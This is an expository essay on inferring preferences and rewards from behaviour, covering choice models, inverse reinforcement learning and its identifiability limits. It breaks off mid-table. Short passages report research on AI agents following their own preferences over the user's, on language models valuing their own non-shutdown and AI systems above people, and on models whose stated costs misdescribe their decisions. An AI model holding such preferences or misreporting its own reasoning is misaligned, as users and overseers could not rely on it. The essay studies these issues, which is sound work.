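In the tea and coffee example, suppose she takes two seconds to choose when the utility gap between the drinks is 1, and one second when it is 2. If she chooses coffee quickly and tea slowly, she feels more strongly on the coffee mornings, so the 60% rate for tea may be misleading. If both choices take two seconds, the gaps are equal and tea is better on average.

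In the general test, tea has at least as high an average utility as coffee if she has chosen it at least as often by every possible deadline. Tea can pass even if her coffee choices are somewhat faster. Suppose 30% of her tea choices and 40% of her coffee choices take less than a second. She has then chosen tea within a second on 18% of all occasions and coffee on 16%, so tea passes at that deadline. The test works because each coffee choice can be paired with a tea choice that was at least as fast, and therefore had at least as large a gap. If tea falls behind at any deadline, the test is inconclusive.

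Response times are also useful to an observer who is willing to assume more about the noise, as the table shows.

| Assumption about the noise | What choice rates reveal | What response times can add |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about which option is better | Which of two options is better, if one passes the test |
| Symmetric around the average gap | Which of two options is better | Which of two options is better when she has only compared each with a third |
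| The same distribution for every pair | Also which is better of two options that she has only compared with a third | How often she would choose each of those two |

Suppose the noise is symmetric and she chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time. The gap is below zero 20% of the time, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average another 20% of the time. These are the fastest quarter of her tea choices. The time that separates them from the rest is therefore how long she takes when the gap is exactly twice its average. If the corresponding time for tea against milk is shorter, the average gap between tea and milk is larger, so she likes coffee more than milk.

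Some evidence suggests that response times carry this kind of information. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues) estimated how strongly people discount delayed rewards, once from their choices between money now and money later and once from how long those choices took. The two estimates were nearly identical.

The method still works with some extra randomness in timing, but it fails if speed has a cause other than strength of preference. Someone who orders coffee out of habit may do so quickly without strongly preferring it. The method also doesn't fix the overall scale of the utilities. If we double every gap between them and assume that she takes as long over a gap of 2 as we previously assumed she took over a gap of 1, the model fits the data equally well. Nor does the method show whether the noise in her choices comes from changes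 in her taste or from mistakes, so a helper who learns that tea is better for her on average still doesn't know whether to overrule her when she asks for coffee.

### AI agents that choose for people

When an AI agent books a commuter's travel, its choices may reflect her preferences, its own or some of each. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models them as a mixture of two Luce rules:

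P(x, S) = α × (Luce rule with weights u) + (1 − α) × (Luce rule with weights v)

The weights u represent the person's preferences, and the weights v represent the agent's own. The agent follows the person's preferences with probability α, which Suleymanov calls compliance. Alignment is how similar v is to u.

An analyst who can observe the person's choices as well as the agent's can usually recover all three. Suppose the commuter's weights for train, bus and bicycle are 3, 2 and 1, as before. The agent picks each a third of the time when all three are available, but picks the train 7 times in 15 when the choice is only between train and bus. Its odds of picking the train over the bus fall from 1 to 7/8 when the bicycle is removed, so it isn't following a single Luce rule.

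The analyst can try different values of α, subtract the person's share from the agent's choice rates, and check whether the remainder follows a Luce rule. With α = 1/4, the remaining odds of train over bus are 0.83 in the larger menu and 0.73 in the smaller one. With α = 1/2, they are 0.5 in both. The agent's weights are then 1, 2 and 3, the reverse of the commuter's. Suleymanov derives a formula for calculating α directly.

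If the agent always chooses as she would, the analyst can't tell whether it shares her preferences or only defers to them. The difference matters because a small drop in compliance does little harm if the agent shares her preferences, but could do a great deal of harm if its preferences are the opposite of hers.

An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can still recover both sets of weights in almost all cases, provided that there are at least four options and the choices violate Luce's condition. But he can't tell which set belongs to the agent and which to the person it sometimes follows. If the two sets are swapped, an agent that follows her three quarters of the time makes the same choices as one that follows her a quarter of the time. The analyst can measure how far apart their preferences are, but he needs some other reason to think that the agent usually obeys her.

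The weak point is the assumption that the person follows a Luce rule. The woman who drives half the time and otherwise takes a bus of either colour does not. Her choices are almost exactly a mixture of two Luce rules, one that nearly always picks the car and one that nearly always picks a bus. An agent that copied her perfectly would therefore appear to obey her half the time and otherwise follow very different preferences of its own. An analyst who could see her choices would notice that she breaks Luce's condition, but one who saw only the agent's choices would have no sign that she does.

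### Estimating what language models care about

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit formula to medical decisions by DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, all of them older AI models now. Each model read about a patient and could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the disease. They asked for this estimate because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choice.

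The researchers then used each system's choices to estimate its disutility for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They set the noise at 1 and reported only the ratios between these disutilities, since the data don't determine their scale. If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a system that can't defer should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 20%, because at 20% diagnosing and not diagnosing have the same expected disutility.

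The estimated costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched 61% to 82% of each system's decisions. The costs the systems reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. Part of this difference is expected because the researchers fitted their estimates to the same decisions. Some systems also deferred almost every time, which makes their choices easy to match but reveals little about how they weigh the two kinds of error. Still, the self-reports described the systems' decisions poorly.

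Telling a system which costs to use usually moved its choices in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's implied cost ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with extensive reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Giving the systems accurate probabilities also made them act as if deferring were worse. If beliefs and costs were separate, Yamin and colleagues could have predicted the benefit of the accurate probabilities by replacing only the beliefs. Predictions made this way had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits. Re-estimating the costs as well raised the correlation to 0.75. This change in costs is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure a system's utilities once and then predict what it will do with better information.

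Other evidence shows more consistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or avoiding being shut down. They repeated each comparison 20 times, half with the options in reverse order, and fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for simulated random answers. Larger models were more consistent. Some preferences were alarming, including cases where a model valued AI systems above people.

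A model can be consistent and still have bad aims, which limits what Andrews's proposal to penalise inconsistency during training can achieve. A developer can apply such a penalty without specifying what the model's objective should be. For stated probabilities, the penalty could be the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the model. If the model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, that profit is 10 pence for every pound staked. Training could reduce the penalty to zero without anyone checking the weather, so the resulting probabilities could still be badly wrong.

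The same is true of utilities. A medical system that treats a false alarm as 100 times worse than a missed disease, and can't defer, will rule the disease out unless its probability is above 99%. It could be perfectly consistent, and so incur no penalty, while sending home nearly everyone who is ill. Andrews therefore recommends such penalties only alongside other training signals.

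## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

A woman who tidies her flat most evenings may enjoy tidying, or she may dislike it but want to wake up to a clean flat. An observer who applies the logit formula to each evening separately can't tell which, because the formula gives tidying a single utility that covers both the work and its result. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to separate the two by modelling how each action changes the situation in which she next chooses. The aim is to infer her *reward function*, which assigns numbers to states and actions and is used in place of utility.

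Most methods assume that the observer already knows the *planner*, the process that turns an agent's rewards into behaviour. Even then, the observer usually can't work out the agent's rewards from her behaviour alone. Not knowing the planner makes the problem harder still.

### Choices that affect later choices

A *Markov decision process* is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Suppose the flat is either clean or messy each day, and the woman either tidies or relaxes. The flat will be clean tomorrow if she tidies and messy if she relaxes. She gets a reward of 2 for each day the flat is clean, and tidying reduces her reward for the day by 0.8. Her discount factor, β, is 0.9, so a reward tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same reward today.

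Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. It depends on the value of each action, including what the action leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

Here V(s) is how good it is for her to be in state s, given how she will choose from then on. If she always took the best action, V(s) would be the highest Q value in that state. An observer would then learn little, because she would tidy every day whether she slightly preferred it or cared about nothing else. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that a constant reward function makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

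Many methods therefore assume that she follows the logit formula, with Q values in place of utilities. If the noise is 1, the value of a state is then

V(s) = ln(sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

This is the *soft Bellman equation*, which replaces the highest Q value with a smoothed version. When one action is far better than the others, V is close to that action's Q value, and when two actions are equally good, V is higher than either one's Q value by ln 2, or about 0.69.

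Both states of the flat offer the same actions with the same consequences, so V(clean) − V(messy) is just the 2 units that a clean flat is worth today. Tidying gains her 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 tomorrow but lowers her reward today by 0.8, so its Q value is 1 higher than that of relaxing. She therefore tidies on 73% of days.

### Maximum-entropy inference

The observer has to infer her reward from the 73%. In the method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, the observer first chooses some *features*, which are quantities her reward might depend on, such as whether the flat is clean. He assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of the features and tries to find the weights.

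He adds up each feature over her record, discounting later days, to get its *feature count*. Many policies would produce the same counts. From these, the method selects the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, so as not to assume any pattern that the data don't require. The solution turns out to be the logit policy above, and the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match between her counts and the policy's. To find them, the observer proceeds as follows:

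1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those weights, which gives a policy.
3. Calculate the feature counts that this policy would produce.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that she accumulates more of than the policy does, lower the weight of any that she accumulates less of, and return to step 2 until the counts match.

Suppose his only feature is a clean flat, and the flat starts out messy. Someone who tidies on 73% of days has an expected count of 0.73 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.73 × 9 ≈ 6.6. With a weight of 0, the policy tidies half the time and its count is 4.5. If he raises the weight by a tenth of the shortfall, to 0.21, the policy tidies 55% of the time and its count rises to 4.9. The process ends at a weight of 1.11, where 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 and the policy tidies 73% of the time.

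This reproduces her behaviour exactly, but a clean flat is really worth 2 to her. The observer's estimate is wrong because he left out her dislike of tidying. Adding tidying as a second feature wouldn't solve the problem, since any pair of weights that satisfies 0.9 × (weight of clean) + (weight of tidying) = 1 fits her behaviour just as well.

### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived these equations in a different way. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's derivation of the logit formula to sequences of choices, in a model of when to replace bus engines. As before, the decision-maker always takes the best action, but part of each action's reward is private, such as the effect of today's mood. If these private rewards vary as McFadden assumed, V satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Economists call this approach *dynamic discrete choice*.

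Rawat and Rust show why the two approaches agree. Ziebart's policy is the one she would choose if she received a bonus for entropy in each state, and this bonus equals the average private reward of the actions she takes in Rust's model. For example, if she tidies half the time, the bonus is 0.69. In Rust's model, she gains the same amount on average by tidying on the days when it appeals to her more and relaxing on the others. The estimates agree too, because the weights that make her choices most likely also make the model's expected feature counts match hers.

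The equivalence is only approximate, because the randomness has a different source in each model. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policy. The economists' version has a more natural interpretation, but it assumes that her moods are independent from one day to the next, an assumption that fails if she has a cold all week.

Researchers in the two fields also use inferred rewards for different purposes. Machine-learning researchers typically use them to train a machine, while economists use them to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market, estimated from data collected when taxes on new cars were high. It predicted that lowering those taxes and raising the tax on petrol would benefit most citizens, increase revenue from cars and reduce emissions. Such a prediction can be wrong even if the model fits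 past behaviour perfectly.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their Q values. Her choices therefore reveal these differences but not the Q values themselves. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but only n × (k − 1) independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one free number for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any V, exactly one reward function produces both that V and her policy.

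If he sets V at 0 everywhere, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she chooses it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a short proof that this always fits. The exponentials of these rewards are the choice probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the soft Bellman equation holds. Under this reward function no state is better than any other, so she never does anything for the sake of its consequences. If she sacrificed her queen in a chess game to force a win, the reward function would attribute the move to a liking for giving up her queen in that position.

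All the other reward functions that fit differ from this one by a *shaping term*. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, we can add

β × (average of h(s′)) − h(s)

to the reward without changing her policy. Each action gains credit for the state it leads to, and she pays the credit back when she leaves that state. In the flat, set h at 2 for clean and 0 for messy:

| Flat today | Action | Reward if she wants a clean flat | Shaping term | Reward if she enjoys tidying |
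|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tidy | 1.2 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | 1 |
| Clean | Relax | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Messy | Tidy | −0.8 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1 |
| Messy | Relax | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The last column describes a woman who enjoys tidying and doesn't care whether the flat is clean. She also tidies on 73% of days. If h is 4 for clean instead, the woman dislikes a clean flat but loves tidying so much that she tolerates the clean flat that results.

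Now suppose a cleaner starts coming every night, so the flat will be clean tomorrow whether or not she tidies. If she wants a clean flat, tidying now gives her a reward of −0.8 and no later benefit, so she does it on only 31% of days. If she enjoys tidying, she continues to do it on 73% of days. Someone deciding whether to hire the cleaner for her needs to know which of these is true, but he can't learn this from data collected before the cleaner came, however much he has.

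If he only wants to compare routines in the flat as it is, he doesn't need to know. If the flat starts out messy, always tidying is worth 10 more than never tidying under either description, leaving aside her changing moods. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that every reward function that fits her behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

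### What restores identification

One remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is already known. This supplies the one missing number per state, so the observer can calculate the other rewards. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of 0 from then on. This is plausible because she gets nothing more from the story.

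In the flat example, the corresponding assumption would be that relaxing is worth 0, which gives the last column of the table. If she really wants a clean flat, relaxing once it is clean is worth 2, and the assumption will lead the observer to predict wrongly that she will go on tidying after the cleaner comes. He can't detect the mistake from her past behaviour, because the fit is perfect either way.

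Another remedy is to watch her in more than one environment. Once the cleaner has started, she tidies on 31% of days, which implies that the reward of tidying itself is −0.8. The observer can then use the earlier data to solve 0.9 × (value of clean) − 0.8 = 1, which gives a value of 2. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant.

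Observing her in a second environment does not always reveal more about her rewards. If tidying raises the chance of a clean flat from 30% to 90% in one home and from 10% to 70% in another, the effect is 60 percentage points in both, so she behaves the same way and the observer learns nothing new. In general, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the observer cannot identify her rewards if shaping in each environment can lead to the same wrong reward function. The method also requires her rewards to stay the same across environments and her behaviour to have adjusted to each one. If she keeps tidying out of habit for the first month in a new home, she will seem to enjoy it.

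Both remedies work only if the observer knows what she believes. Suppose she expects her flatmate to undo her tidying half the time, although he never does, and a clean flat is worth 4 to her. Tidying is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 − 0.8 = 1 more than relaxing, as before. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming *rational expectations*, which means her beliefs match the real transition probabilities. The observer can then estimate her beliefs from what happens to the flat. He still needs one of the two remedies to find her rewards, and usually has to assume a discount factor too. Rawat and Rust note that methods which avoid estimating the transition probabilities still depend on rational expectations, though less visibly.

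### Choosing where to watch

If several environments are available, an observer can choose the ones from which he will learn most. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose that the observer first watch an expert in each environment in turn, until he has a rough estimate of the rewards. He then always picks the environment whose best policy depends most on the parts of the reward he is still unsure about. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from relying on his estimate then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, in every available environment. In other environments, part of the error may never disappear, because they can depend on aspects of the reward that he cannot infer from the available ones.

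They tested the method on simulated experts. In one test, the experts moved through 100 small mazes with three goal squares of unknown value. A version of the method that skipped the initial round learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an observer who went through the mazes in order did from 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no square she can reach is better than the others.

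Another test used ten randomly generated training environments that differed from one another to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Choosing environments actively, without the initial round | 12.6 |
| Choosing actively after the initial round | 13.6 |
| Taking the environments in turn | 19.6 |
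| Copying the expert's behaviour in one environment | 20.0 |
| Inferring rewards in one environment | 24.4 |

Rewards inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than copying what the expert did in the original one, even though people often justify inferring rewards on the grounds that they will carry over to new situations when copied behaviour won't. The simulated experts followed the logit model exactly, with a known amount of noise. Real people don't, and their home lives are much harder to rearrange than a maze or a driving simulator.

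### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), which inferred what travellers care about from 110 million trips. The states in its model are about 200 million stretches of road, and the actions are turns. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters, and the final training run took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

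They measured how often the best route under the inferred rewards exactly matched the route a traveller took. For driving worldwide, the match rate was 50%, compared with 43% for a method that chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This is a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in a smaller set of cities, the relative improvement was 24.1%. Most of the gain came from learning rewards at all, since the new algorithm beat the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method by only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers.

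The algorithm assumes that travellers compare all possible paths for the next few turns and consider only the best path beyond that. Looking ahead ten steps in this way gave more accurate routes and 70% faster training than the maximum-entropy method, which considers every path to the destination. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan like this.

Shaping does little harm in this setting because it can't change which route is best, even if a road closes. The model has no discounting and each turn leads to a known road, so shaping adds h(s′) − h(s) to the reward at every step. Over a whole route, these terms sum to h(destination) − h(origin), which is the same for every route between the two places.

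But not all the inferred rewards represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. The model corrected for this error by learning a large positive reward for that stretch, which presumably doesn't reflect any special preference for it among drivers. If someone fixed the map without retraining the model, the reward would be wrong. Barnes and colleagues also found that rewards learned in one region predicted routes less well in others. They interpret this as a sign of differences in local preferences, though local conditions missing from the data could have the same effect.

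### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

In some settings the observer knows the reward and can infer beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where professional players aim their serves. They set the reward at 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, since the server wants to win. He can serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The state includes the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of recent serves. They wanted to infer how likely the server thinks each serve is to land in, and how likely he thinks he is to win the rally if it does.

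If a server mixes directions optimally against an opponent who does the same, every direction must give him the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise he should use the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chances differed between directions. They estimate that Nadal, who won 71% of his service games against Djokovic, could have won about 92% with the best choice of directions if Djokovic hadn't adapted. Djokovic would eventually have adapted, so the real gain would be smaller.

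To explain these choices, Anderson and colleagues looked for beliefs that fitted both the serves and their outcomes. The answer depended on how far ahead they assumed a server plans. The table shows how often four of the servers won, and how often they would have expected to win according to the inferred beliefs:

| Server and receiver | Actual win rate | Expected, if he plans for the current point | Expected, if he plans for the whole game |
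|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

If the servers plan for the whole game, most of them must be far too pessimistic. A model in which the server thinks only about the current point or the current serve best fitted seven of the ten pairings in the study. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers choose badly mainly because they have wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not because they can't work out the best response to those beliefs.

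The planning horizon has little effect on how well the players could play, but it greatly changes the beliefs an observer attributes to them. With accurate beliefs, Federer would win about 89% of his service games against Nadal whether he planned for the point or for the game. Even when the reward is as clear as winning, an observer needs the right model of how the players plan before he can trust the beliefs he infers.

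### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even if the observer knows what the agent wants and knows that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its current environment. This is because the observer can't see the agent's *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what.

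Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prescribes B. Two fifths of the patients have healthy blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A for half. The hospital then wants to use the system for people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

The patients whose blood pressure was already healthy contribute 0.4 to B's success rate and 0.2 to A's, as before. But the data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were healthy. They may differ in other ways, such as fitness, so the system doesn't have to expect them to respond like the first group. If it believes that A would work for all of them and B for none, it expects success rates of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. If it believes the reverse, it expects 0.2 for A and 1 for B. B's advantage in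 the system's view could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

He could if the new situation were more familiar. If 80% of the patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked for the same shares of them, B's advantage would be at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and he could be sure the system would prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which behaviour rules out a decision, and show that watching the agent in several environments narrows the range. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out anything.

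These bounds are worst cases over every world model that fits the data, so an observer who knows something about how the system represents causes can narrow them. But they also assume that the observer has recorded the outcome the system is trying to achieve. If the system instead pursues a related goal that is met in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good, the range in the original example widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If there is no known connection between the recorded outcome and the system's goal, its past behaviour puts no limit on what it might do.

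## Inferring values when the person's errors are unknown

An observer who knows a person's planner, the process that turns her rewards into behaviour, can narrow down what she wants. Usually he doesn't know the planner, so he has to infer both it and the rewards from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that he can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even if he can predict everything the person will ever do.

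### Any reward fits any behaviour

Suppose a woman eats cake every night. She probably likes cake and acts sensibly. But she might instead hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or eat it from habit without caring either way:

| Explanation | Reward for eating cake | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
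| Perverse cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann write a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The table's construction works for any policy, however complicated. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, a planner that takes the highest immediate reward reproduces her behaviour. If the signs of the rewards are reversed, a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward reproduces it too. The creature of habit's planner returns the same policy for every reward function, so her behaviour can't rule out any of them.

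Observing a person in enough different environments removes the ambiguity that comes from reward shaping, but it can't distinguish the perverse cake hater from the rational cake lover, because they act the same in every environment. Asking her whether she likes cake doesn't help either, because answering is another action, and a planner that makes her eat what she hates can also make her say that she loves it. Lewis reached a similar conclusion about beliefs and desires while assuming that people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, which leaves the range of possible rewards unlimited.

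### What a wrong guess could cost

A helper can't escape this problem by being cautious. Suppose he decides each night whether to serve the woman cake or fruit, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. His *regret* is the difference between the best result he could have achieved and the result he did achieve, so it is at most 2. If he serves cake with probability q, his average regret is 2(1 − q) if cake is worth 1 and fruit −1, and 2q if the values are reversed. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Tossing a coin keeps his average regret to 1 in both cases, and any other policy gives him a higher average regret in one of them.

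Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result, which has the same form, from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which his regret is at least half the largest possible.

This is a worst case. A helper who thinks the person is a thousand times more likely to be the cake lover than the cake hater will serve cake and expect to do well. But he can't have got those odds from her behaviour, because both explanations predict it perfectly.

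### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, so scientists prefer simple ones. The perverse cake hater seems far-fetched, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would exclude her too. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

If a planner and a reward function together fit the woman's behaviour, running the planner on the rewards produces her policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines of code turn that shortest program into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs also takes only a few lines, so the exact opposite of the true explanation is about as simple as the true one.

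Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a believable explanation is more complex than the three in the table. It has to include the size of each of the person's biases. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking about a high number, even an irrelevant one such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include judgements about what counts as a mistake, and the policy doesn't contain those judgements. They present this part as a conjecture, which could be false if the brain applies a compact planner to a compact set of rewards. The true explanation would then be among the simplest, but so would its opposite, so simplicity still wouldn't show whether she likes the cake.

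The argument depends on the programming language. If a language abbreviates the true explanation to "0" and needs a long program for every other explanation, the simplest explanation is the true one. The lengths of the shortest programs for an explanation in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the highest value have short programs, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

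I think the restriction is fair, because only someone who already knew the answer could design a language that favours it. The phrase "about equally simple" is weaker, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of only 10 bits makes one explanation 1,024 times as probable as another. But such small differences depend on arbitrary details of the language. The cake lover's program may be slightly shorter if the language has a built-in command only for finding the largest value, and the cake hater's may be if it has one only for finding the smallest.

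Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the creature of habit, who needs no planning. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be similarly complex excludes all three explanations in the table, but it allows mixtures, such as a woman who acts from habit in half of all situations and maximises her rewards in the rest.

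### Why better prediction does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the person's whole policy, so a better predictor can't help him. This matters because predictors have improved greatly. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model on data from psychological experiments. The model predicted people's individual responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, according to a critical commentary, *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

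Some critics doubt that Centaur responds as people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task descriptions in Centaur's prompts with the instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur often still gave the correct answers to the original tasks, which suggests it had learned statistical shortcuts. O'Grady (2025) reports that it also recalled more digits than people do and had superhuman reaction times.

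These faults might disappear in a better model, but another criticism would remain. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses the example of the "two-step task", in which a person's first choice affects which second choice she gets. Some people plan ahead, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture of strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. Matching people's behaviour, including their mistakes, therefore doesn't reveal how they produce it.

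A person may smoke every day, wish to quit and regret each cigarette. A perfect successor to Centaur would predict every cigarette and every expression of regret, but the observer would still have to decide whether the smoking or the regret reflects what the smoker values.

### Modelling ignorance and temptation

The smoker example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), in which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to infer preferences by building particular errors into the planner. They modelled false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and a step is a day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they count for $3.44 and $3.23, and she will change her mind when the 30th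 day comes.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 15. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps further along the same road. When she sets out, the doughnut counts for 8/4 = 2 and the café for 15/6 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 8 and the café for 15/3 = 5, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this switch "naive" and someone who does "sophisticated". A sophisticated person may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

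An observer who ignored temptation would conclude that she prefers doughnuts, or that she chooses almost at random. If he knows that she is naive and that k = 1, he can infer that the café is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut. If it were worth less, she would have planned to stop at the shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past.

Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise. In one test, a person ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

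They compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. Another experiment, with 120 participants, gives better support. These participants had already seen evidence that the person liked the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the route. Without that evidence, people more often suggested false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. The program's three most likely explanations were the same as theirs.

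The program treats undiscounted utilities as what the person really wants, but we can't confirm this from her route. One could also hold that she knows what she wants when she smells the doughnuts, and that her earlier plan was the mistake.

### Learning the errors from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias may do worse than one who assumes none. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If the observer blames hyperbolic discounting when the real problem was overoptimism, he may infer that she enjoys writing late at night. A helper acting on that inference might delete the paper so that she could write it again.

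Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), where they tried to learn the planner with a neural network. To get around the problem of unlimited explanations, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person plans almost perfectly.

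Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small mazes. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise. They inferred each person's rewards, worked out the best plan for those rewards, and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The average share was 67% when the network was based on perfect planning and 80% when it was based on the logit formula. Learning the planner raised the average to 90% when the observer knew some of the rewards, and to about 86% when he assumed nearly perfect planning.

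Shah and colleagues concluded that these gains were smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planning algorithm. For people who planned perfectly, the exact algorithm earned 98%, and the network that had learned from known rewards earned 87%. But their full results are more favourable to learning. Across all 12 kinds of people, the exact algorithm averaged only 72%, because it earned less than 9% for two of the noisy ones.

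They also measured how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls of the maze had changed. These are the results for people who planned perfectly:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
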